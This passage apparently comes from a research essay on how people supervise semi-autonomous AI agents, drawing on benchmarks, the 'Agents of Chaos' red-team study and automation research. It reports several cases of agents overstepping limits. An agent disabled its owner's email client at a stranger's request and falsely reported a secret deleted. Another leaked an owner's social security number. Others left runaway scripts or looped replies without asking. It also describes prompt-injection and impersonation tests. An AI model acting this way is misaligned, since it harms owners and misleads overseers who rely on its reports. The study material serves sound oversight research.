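| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The figures give the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. Trinh and colleagues had discarded tasks that models could often solve by guessing, so *p* was close to zero. Asking a question took only the effort of writing it, so *a* was almost nothing. Under the rule for acting or asking, the agents should clearly have asked, yet they often guessed.

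The table makes the agents look somewhat worse at asking than they were, because a single unresolved gap failed a task. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If gaps were independent, an agent with that rate would resolve all four gaps in a typical task in only about 14% of attempts. GPT-5.4 had a more basic problem, since it resolved only 23% of the gaps.

An agent may notice a problem and still not ask for help. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An instruction to "ask when you are unsure" might not help such an agent, because it had already identified the difficulty.

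A developer also can't solve this by making the agent ask everything at the start. When Claude could read the database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Many gaps became visible only after work began. The refund agent, for instance, has no reason to ask about the 30-day limit until it looks up the delivery date.

Newer models ask more, though still not often. *PersonaCUABench* found that, in tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant. When *PersonaCUABench* compared attempts at the same task with and without a question, four models scored higher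 when they asked and five scored lower.

What an agent asks matters as much as its decision to ask. If a refund agent writes "What should I do about this claim?", an employee has to repeat the agent's work. It would be more useful for the agent to report that a lamp arrived 33 days ago, that the customer says she complained within 30 days, and that it can't search old emails. The agent would then ask whether an earlier complaint extends the 30-day refund limit, and the software would block the refund until the employee replied.

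Agents seem to ask about permission especially rarely. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks with unclear goals or constraints, such as which data they could open and which changes needed approval. Agents were less likely to comply with constraints that were unclear, and they seldom asked for clarification. The paper recommends stating permissions before delegating the task. For example, a user should say whether permission to inspect a report also covers the underlying records.

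Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, to ask better questions, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Its questions improved, and it solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the skill is general. But every gap in the benchmark had a single correct answer on file, so the results don't show that a model would learn to recognise when an ordinary-looking decision belongs to the shop's manager.

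### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) examined these abilities in working agents with real tools. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using, testing and trying to break agents built with OpenClaw. Four of the six named agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. It could send email, post on the chat service Discord, run any shell command and edit its own operating instructions. Some also had administrator rights on their machines. Every agent had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it, but other researchers could message it too.

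A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash gave it a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, Ash proposed resetting the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and asked again before disabling its email client. It then claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to set up the email client again.

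Ash asked twice before acting. The email account belonged to its owner, but Ash asked the person who wanted the deletion. Under the rule for acting or asking, her answer was worth little because she could only confirm her own wishes.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version. In a related test, a researcher told Ash and another agent to keep replying to each other, and they continued for at least nine days. The conversation cost little because it used only about 60,000 tokens, but neither agent asked its owner whether to continue.

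False reports appeared in other cases too. When a researcher complained about being named in a public post, Ash said it had deleted the record. It had removed names from its memory files, but they remained in its current context. Under further pressure, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied to the next person who wrote. A false report can prevent a handoff, because an owner who reads that a task is complete has no reason to step in.

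The same agents that failed to consult their owners about risky actions often consulted them about routine ones. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes or at a set time, so an agent could keep a list of steps and work through it without further prompting. The agents rarely used the feature this way. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously.

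### Requests the agents refused

The study also describes five tests in which the agents largely resisted the researchers. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of messages that used fake system tags to claim special authority. It also decoded a hidden instruction to spread a malicious message and declined to follow it. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher described the request as a harmless exercise.

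An agent called Jarvis refused a researcher's direct request for its owner's social security number, but when he asked for the emails that contained it, Jarvis supplied them in full, including the number and the owner's bank details. It later refused the same researcher's request to alter stored emails directly, although it had the technical access. The agents seem to have recognised requests that resembled well-known kinds of abuse more reliably than ordinary requests from someone without authority.

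Some refusals relied on weak checks. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim were true.

The clearest example of a good handoff came from the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher asked each of them to move a file. Mira complied, but Doug refused and warned Mira that the requests resembled an attempt to probe their systems. Mira had already moved the file, but it then asked the right person, their owner, how cautious it should be with such requests.

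### L4 actions with L2 understanding

The study, which Mirsky co-authored, concludes that the agents took actions appropriate to her L4 with L2 understanding. They could install software and change their own configuration, but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. The study calls this mismatch the autonomy-competence gap.

Mirsky's scale ranks how independently an agent makes decisions, so it doesn't strictly have "L4 actions" or "L2 understanding". Installing software, for example, doesn't by itself show a high level of autonomy, because a simple script can do it too. It is clearer to say that the owners gave the agents more access and freedom than the agents' judgement could support. On that reading, human decisions partly caused the gap, and an owner can narrow it by removing an agent's shell access without changing the model.

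The evidence shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Twenty researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single success was enough to demonstrate one. Several tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. Ordinary users would probably cause fewer failures.

Faulty software may explain some of the behaviour. Scheduled wake-ups often failed to run, which could have discouraged the agents from using them, but even after an upgrade the agents didn't use them on their own. The missing deletion tool explains why Ash disabled its email client, but not why it consulted the wrong person. With a working tool, Ash might have deleted the email at her request, and the owner might never have noticed.

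Newer models may also have better judgment. The study tested Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so its results don't show how stronger, more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would behave with the same permissions. Agents rarely asked useful questions in *PersonaCUABench*, which suggests that the problem remains, though that benchmark tested how they handled missing requirements, not whether they respected an owner's authority.

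These agents sometimes recognised that a decision belonged to someone else, as Mira eventually did, but not reliably enough for an owner to depend on it. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the study's slogan.

### Which failures can better engineering fix?

*Agents of Chaos* divides failures into contingent ones, which better engineering would probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design. An agent's lack of a private workspace is contingent. If the agent also fails to understand who can read its workspace, that failure may be fundamental and remain even after a developer supplies a private one. According to the study, the line between the two groups isn't always clear.

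The study's main example of a fundamental failure is prompt injection. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text in the same context window, and has no reliable way to tell which has authority. The study also describes the agents as having no model of whom they serve or of their own limits. It suggests that extra software around the model may not be enough to close the autonomy-competence gap.

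This may be too pessimistic for an agent with a narrow job. The impersonator fooled Ash by changing a display name, but software could have checked the permanent account number behind the name before passing on any command, so the model wouldn't have had to judge authority itself. The training results from Trinh and colleagues also suggest that agents fail to ask at least partly because they haven't had enough practice.

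The refund agent's software can verify the customer's identity and hold every claim outside the 30-day limit for an employee authorized to decide it. But the shop can write such rules only for cases it has thought of. Suppose a customer reports within a week that her $45 lamp arrived cracked, attaches a clear photograph, and mentions that it gave her son an electric shock. The claim meets every condition for a refund, so the agent could correctly pay her and close the case without telling anyone that the shop may be selling a dangerous lamp.

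## How people supervise partly autonomous agents

An employee who read the message about the electric shock would probably take the lamp off sale that day. Whether anyone reads it in time depends on how the shop supervises its agent. Staff can approve each action before it happens, monitor the agent while it works, or review the results afterwards.

### Before, during and after an action

When staff approve actions, the software holds each one until a person allows it. The employee can take as long as the customer will wait, but the request may not show the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent misreads a complaint about one broken lamp and asks to refund $135 for three. The request reads "Damage claim, three lamps, reported within 30 days" and looks valid. To catch the mistake, the employee has to read the customer's message herself, which repeats part of the agent's work.

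Monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in if something goes wrong. The agent works at its own pace, so the person has to recognise a bad step before the tool call goes through. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting emails but had to run to her computer to stop it.

An employee who reviews the closed claims each evening can compare the message, the order and the payment without time pressure. But she can only fix mistakes that are still reversible, such as a wrong refund the shop hasn't yet sent. She also has to notice omissions. In the electric-shock case, every record would look correct, and the only fault would be that nobody passed on a warning.

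### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the work left to humans more difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator has to check that the system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

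Both skills fade because the automation has taken away the chance to practice them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it. The operator therefore becomes more important as the system becomes more advanced, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes as Bainbridge's first irony. Employers can't solve the problem by hiring unskilled monitors, who wouldn't know what to look for.

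Before the shop had an agent, an employee might have handled 50 claims a day, most of them simple. Now she sees only the large payments and the complaints about the agent's mistakes. She has to judge the hardest cases without seeing the ordinary ones that taught her what a genuine damage photograph looks like, and a colleague hired last month has never handled an ordinary claim.

The argument about time applies less to the shop, because an employee can usually think about a refund for an hour, while an operator who takes over an unstable industrial process may have minutes to act. But the employee still has to work out what the agent misunderstood, so the argument about diagnosis applies fully.

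### Eighteen experiments on automation

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of any of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, or if it also took over later ones.

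The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if, in every pair of conditions in an experiment, the more automated one also ranked higher on the measure in question. It is −1 if the more automated one ranked lower in every pair, and close to 0 if there is no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
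| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next. The correlation for workload fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Onnasch and colleagues used rankings because the original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the figures show how consistently the results pointed one way but not how much worse people performed.

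The trade-off was strongest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for manual performance after it failed. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1.

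The refund agent is past that line because it chooses the action in every claim under $100. A more cautious design would let it collect the order, the photograph and the relevant policy, and leave the choice to an employee. Another experiment supports this division of work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

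Intermediate automation is not necessarily the safest kind. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and they doubted the simple advice that medium levels are best.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from laboratory experiments like these can predict performance in reasonably complex systems, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The evidence from partly automated cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found that partial automation disturbed drivers' mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

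The experiments on manual performance examined complete breakdowns, after which a person had to do the job alone. But a refund agent that pays the wrong customer keeps answering messages, and its tool returns a success message. Staff must first discover the failure, so the result on situation awareness is probably more relevant to the shop than the result on manual performance.

### Was that step part of a plan?

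Pilots can lose track of what an autopilot is doing even when it works as designed. An autopilot has several modes, and the mode determines how it responds to an instruction. It may, for example, treat the same number as an angle of descent in one mode and as a rate of descent in another. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot believes the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another. The pilot's instructions then produce unexpected results.

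An agent that plans only some of the time is also hard to predict from its log. Suppose an employee watches the refund agent look up an order and pay $45. The agent may have followed a plan that included checking the photograph and looking for earlier refunds, or it may have responded automatically to the words "arrived cracked". The log shows the same two tool calls either way. The employee can reasonably expect the agent to handle the next claim with similar care only if it followed a plan for this one.

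Cockpit designers can display which mode an autopilot is in, because engineers defined the modes and the software records the active one. An agent built on a language model has no such record of whether it planned a step. Even when an action matches a written plan, the agent may have taken it by reflex and matched the plan by chance.

Compaction can also change an agent's behaviour without the user seeing it. If Yue's explanation of the deleted emails is right, nothing on her screen showed that the agent had lost her instruction to wait.

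The software could require a written plan and show it beside each action, so an observer could see when the agent departed from it. But the observer would also have to notice when the plan itself was wrong.

### Showing people the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice flawed plans, using results from 248 of the participants recruited online. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. The simulated tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a repair. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed.

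The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could correct or replace each action during execution, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The table gives the share of correct final results for three of the tasks and for all six combined.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
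| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The plan for the currency task combined two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Participants who could edit the plan sometimes separated the transactions. Those who joined only at the execution stage could see that a transaction was missing but could not add a step. The original plan for the alarm task was already correct, and some participants made it worse.

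Involving people in execution clearly improved the results only in the trip task. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and involvement helped because people could reject the itinerary when the agent chose it. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Involving users also did not improve calibrated trust, which He and colleagues defined as trusting correct work and distrusting incorrect work. In the repair task, 90% of participants with no involvement trusted the flawed plan, as did 97% of those who could intervene only during execution. The plans looked right because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. People who took part in planning or execution reported higher mental load and less confidence in the stage they had worked on.

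Even with a high-quality plan, the agent reached a wrong result in 235 of 717 attempts, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. An employee who approved only the refund agent's plans would miss these errors.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026, so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents. Better models might be easier to supervise because they make fewer mistakes, or harder because their mistakes are more plausible. The participants also had little at stake, since the money was simulated and a correct result earned them a bonus of five pence.

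### Approving every message or only the risky ones

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three degrees of autonomy. Each of the 450 participants had an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, the participants gave real personal information and marked what they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

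With no autonomy, the agent needed approval for every message. With full autonomy, it sent every message itself and the participant could only watch. With risk-contingent autonomy, it sent most messages itself but held a message for approval when a second language model detected sensitive information. The experiment also varied how much personal information the agent could use, which made nine conditions of 50 people each.

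The results on supervision come from the 150 people whose agents could use everything, including the secrets. Each of these agents disclosed at least one marked item in its messages. Afterwards, 68% of the participants with risk-contingent autonomy said the messages had contained sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk-contingent autonomy helped people identify leaks, but the evidence is thin. In groups of 50, the percentages correspond to 34, 31 and 29 people, and differences of three to five could easily arise by chance. Noticing leaks also didn't lead to more corrections. With risk-contingent autonomy, 28 people removed at least one sensitive item, compared with 30 in the group that approved every message.

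The evidence for an effect on people's feelings is stronger. When the agent could use everything, participants with risk-contingent autonomy felt more in control than those who approved every message, although they actually had less. They also reported more trust and less concern about privacy. That combination is a risk for a shop, because staff who feel more in control may check less.

Human annotators judged all 2,250 messages the agents wrote and found that the detector had raised only three false alarms but missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. Under risk-contingent autonomy, a message the detector misses goes out without anyone approving it. The researchers also replaced 11 participants for whom the detector missed a disclosure and never gave a correct reminder. This ensured that everyone experienced the arrangement as intended, but it removed some of the cases in which the arrangement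 worked worst.

More than a third of the 150 people in the three groups overlooked disclosures of information that they themselves had marked as private shortly before. An employee who checks a stranger's order has far less reason to notice that something is wrong.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention that can occur when a person has to approve many actions in a row. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on it to explain why constant approval didn't make people feel more in control. However, they didn't measure fatigue, and each agent wrote only five messages, too few for fatigue to be a likely explanation of what people missed.

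Suppose the shop's agent proposes 200 actions a day and 4 of them are harmful. An employee who is too tired to read the proposals and approves them all still makes the right decision 196 times, so she rarely sees a reason to check.

At first she reads carefully and detects 90% of the harmful actions, which average four a day. She misses an average of two in a five-day week. After some months she detects only 50% and misses ten a week, five times as many, although her detection rate has fallen by less than half. The shop's records would show no change, because a person still approves every action.

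Checking an agent's actions also takes time. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, 200 checks take an hour and 40 minutes. An employee under pressure from other work can save most of that time by clicking "approve" without reading.

The fall from 90% to 50% is an assumption. Neither He and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues followed anyone through a long series of approvals. A shop could measure its own rate by adding a few claims with known mistakes to the queue each week and counting how many the staff catch.

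### What users of Claude Code do

Evidence from daily use comes mainly from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval.

The study measured the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January.

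Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the run.

Approval fatigue could produce the same rise in automatic approval. The company points out that a preference for fewer prompts could too, because users have to change the default setting themselves. The interruptions suggest that experienced users do pay attention, but they don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The shop would also need to know how many harmful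 actions nobody stopped, which the study didn't count.

The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Other agents have shown the same weakness in tests.

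People were less involved in more complex tasks. In a separate sample of tool calls that other companies' software made to Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

### The "deployment overhang"

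Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As evidence, it notes that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping whenever a better model came out. It also notes that between August and December, the agent's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

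The company also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The company says the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and the other measures how long the agent ran.

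The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. If a model improves, it will probably succeed more often and need less help, whether or not it had unused capacity before. A 50% success rate is also too low to justify leaving an agent unsupervised on important work. The overhang concerns what the agent can do, but a user may be worried about whether it will stop when it should, and watching a capable agent closely for that reason doesn't waste its abilities.

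Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent do more, so outside researchers should test this claim before anyone relies on it, but they would need data that only the company holds. For privacy reasons, even its own researchers couldn't read the sessions, so they relied on Claude to classify them. To its credit, the company published these limits with its results.

### Do experts supervise better?

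Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) bears on Bainbridge's point about skill. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

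Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, not their job or general coding ability. An instruction from a novice typically led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Novices reached verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

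These results fit the argument that a supervisor has to understand the work, and they suggest that a working knowledge brings most of the benefit. However, the measurements may exaggerate the connection between expertise and success. Claude rated people as more expert partly because of what they asked it to verify, and a session with more tests is also more likely to contain the evidence that counts as verified success. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, values and occupations, but this doesn't remove the overlap between the two ratings.

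The study also doesn't show whether users' skills fade. If the agent makes four in five execution decisions, its users get less practice at making them, and seven months is a short time to see the effect. Most experts in 2026 learned their trade before they had such agents.

### Fewer interventions in better places

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It focuses instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend handing control to people at carefully chosen moments.

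The example of the 200 actions shows when this works. Suppose software flags the risky actions and the employee sees only those. Let *r* be the share of harmful actions that the software flags, *s* the share of flagged harmful actions that she detects, and *d* the share she would detect if she had to check everything. Selective checking stops more harm if:

*rs* > *d*

If the software flags 84% of the harmful actions, about the detector's rate in the group-chat experiment, and the employee catches 90% of those, together they stop about 76%. An employee who checks everything would stop 50% when tired and 90% when attentive. On an average day, selective checking would let through about one harmful action, compared with 2 for the tired employee and 0.4 for the attentive one. So the case for fewer interventions depends on how much attention declines, the factor researchers have measured least.

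It also depends on the software checking for the right problems. The detector in the group chat searched for only one kind. No one at the shop would have thought to make the software flag the word "shock" in a valid $45 claim, but an employee who read every message might have stopped at it, even when tired.

Irreversible actions are the easiest to select for approval, because the software can recognise many of them by the tool they use. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would need approval for one or two of them. But nearly half of that sample was software engineering, where people can usually test and undo changes. Much of the refund agent's work consists of payments and emails to customers, which are hard to take back. The shop would have to choose which of these to hold for approval, for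 example refunds to customers who have already had one that month, and any email that promises money.

Such a selection leaves the staff with only the large, unusual and suspicious claims, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. The shop could counter this by giving each employee a few ordinary claims a day to settle entirely without the agent's help. This would take some of the time the agent saves, but the staff would keep seeing normal claims.

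## How builders misjudge their agents' autonomy

A shop needs to know what its agent does without approval before it can sensibly choose which actions to hold for approval. Even the builders, who chose the model, wrote the instructions and connected the tools, may not know this, because an agent that chooses some of its own steps can do more or less than they planned.

### Intended, permitted and exercised autonomy

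Intended autonomy is what the builders mean the agent to do without a person directing or approving it. Permitted autonomy is what the software and credentials would let it do without that direction or approval. Exercised autonomy is what it actually does without direction or approval in ordinary use. A misjudgement is a mismatch among the three that the builders haven't noticed.

Suppose the shop's manager wants the refund agent to settle clear claims on its own and leave unusual ones to staff. A month of 1,500 claims might look like this, using invented figures.

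| Action without a person | Intended | Permitted | Exercised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $100 on a clear damage claim | Yes | Yes | 1,100 times |
| Refund up to $100 on a claim outside the 30-day limit | No | Yes | 14 times |
| Promise more than $100 by email | No | Yes | Never |
| Offer a replacement instead of money | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Refund more than $100 | No | No | Never |

The misjudgement about the 14 late claims has already cost money. The email promises have cost nothing so far, and the month's log contains no sign of them. With replacements, the manager makes the opposite mistake and overestimates the agent's autonomy, thinking it chooses between two remedies when it always pays.

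Builders can intend an agent to have more autonomy than its software and credentials permit, but the agent can't exercise the excess.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Sometimes a company buys a workflow that the seller calls an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold to the public as AI agents. They recorded what the sellers said and didn't require a product to use tools or carry out several steps. They note that some products labeled as agents may not fully have any of the properties that usually define one. A shop that buys such a workflow may expect it to detect an odd claim, but its fixed sequence of steps will process that claim like all the others.

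A good demonstration can also mislead. In the second part of their study, Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who had never used an agent try tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides with Manus or OpenAI's Operator, two commercial agents that can control a computer. The researchers chose tasks they knew were simple and feasible. Participants generally completed them and were impressed, yet 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants didn't realise anything had failed.

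If no website blocks the agent during a demonstration, the buyer doesn't learn how it behaves when blocked. Similarly, when a refund agent pays ten clear claims in front of the manager, she learns that it can use the refund tool, but not whether it would leave the 33-day claim to her.

Builders often underestimate an agent's autonomy because its job sounds modest. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. One of its examples is an email summariser that can also send and delete messages without confirmation. People who think of it as a summariser have little reason to supervise it. The shop could make the same mistake with an assistant that drafts replies for staff but runs under the manager's login, which can issue refunds of any size.

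### What builders report about deployed agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked builders what they had deployed. They received 306 survey responses in 2025 and based their main analysis on the 86 about systems in production or pilots. They also interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and 6 with pilots.

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened (the paper's main text has "fewer than 10"), and 47% took fewer than five. When asked how they evaluate their agents, 74% of respondents said people check the outputs, 52% said they use a language model as a judge, and 42% said they use fixed rules. Some respondents use several methods.

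Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions with real users. Such a team may first learn how its agent handles a rare case when a customer brings one.

Most of the 20 systems were closer to workflows than to agents that plan for themselves. In 16 of them, the builders had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One healthcare system always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model has freedom only within each task. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in an isolated test environment. The teams said they deliberately restricted autonomy to keep their systems reliable. They seem to have designed around the limits they saw, which is evidence against the idea that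 builders generally overestimate their agents.

The sample is narrow, however. Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through AI events, an online course and professional networks, and began the interviews with teams they already knew. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers set out to study successful deployments, so their findings offer little evidence about builders whose agents failed. All the survey questions were optional, and only 60 people answered the question about steps and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even in a random sample, the margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points. The researchers advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

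The larger problem with using the survey to study misjudgement is that builders supplied all the figures. The 68% is the share who reported that their agents run for only a few steps alone, and nobody compared the reports with logs. If builders are wrong about how long their agents run alone, the survey's results will contain the same error. Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits as follow-up work.

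### Why ten steps can still do great harm

A step limit restricts how many actions an agent takes between checks. If the largest loss from any one step is *h*, then *n* steps can cause a total loss of up to *n* × *h*. Cutting *n* from 100 to 10 lowers that maximum by 90% but doesn't change *h*.

The refund agent needs three steps for an ordinary claim (a lookup, a refund and an email), so a ten-step limit would never interrupt it. Because the software holds refunds above $100, ten refunds in a row could cost at most $1,000. But if an agent's credential lets it delete the company's database, *h* is the value of that database, and the PocketOS agent deleted a database with a single request.

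Builders also differ in what they count as a step. If an agent writes and runs a program that renames 900 files, some builders may count that as a single step.

Limiting the number of steps an agent can take before a person checks its work helps keep mistakes from accumulating. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 9.6% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A limit also stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. But it doesn't prevent a harmful action within the allowed steps. A person who reviews the work after step 10 can't stop a payment the agent made at step 2.

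### Has anyone compared builders' beliefs with the facts?

Researchers could test directly whether builders misjudge their agents' autonomy by asking them what their agent can do and how often it acts alone, then comparing the answers with the agent's permissions and logs. No published study appears to have done this. Shome and colleagues come close, but they examined marketing copy, which doesn't show what a product's engineers believe, and their user study didn't measure autonomy.

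Researchers in several studies have asked people how much autonomy they give AI agents or would accept. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers reported how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work only 2.1%. Developers may still adjust autonomy to the task, because the remaining 70% includes how each developer varied it from task to task. But two agents doing the same job may have quite different autonomy, so a builder can't safely assume that an agent is typical of its kind. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft, most of whom accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. These answers are preferences, which the developers could hold without knowing what their own tools do.

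Someone who writes a rule telling an agent to "ask me" intends to stay in control, but the rule permits whatever she later approves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds, some of whom wrote permission rules for an agent. Most of their rules told the agent to ask. Most of the overreach that went ahead did so after a participant had approved it at the time.

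People who know how an agent works may still experience it as independent. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) interviewed people who had configured their own AI companions. They understood mechanisms such as scheduled wake-ups but still felt that the companions were independent. Someone can feel this way without holding a false belief about an agent's permissions.

In one documented case, the founder of PocketOS said he hadn't known that his token could delete volumes. But the five errors below are inferences from how agents and permissions work, and nobody has measured how often builders make them.

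### Five likely errors

A builder who infers an agent's autonomy from its capability can overestimate or underestimate it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a system at ExxonMobil that queries databases, interprets engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It only advises engineers, partly because nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down a well. Anyone who judged it by its abilities would overestimate its autonomy. The shop could underestimate its agent's autonomy if it switched to a cheaper, weaker model, began to think of the agent as a simple bot and stopped reviewing its claims. The weaker model could still pay $100 without approval. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" argument also starts from capability, but it concerns how much autonomy agents could handle rather than how much they have.

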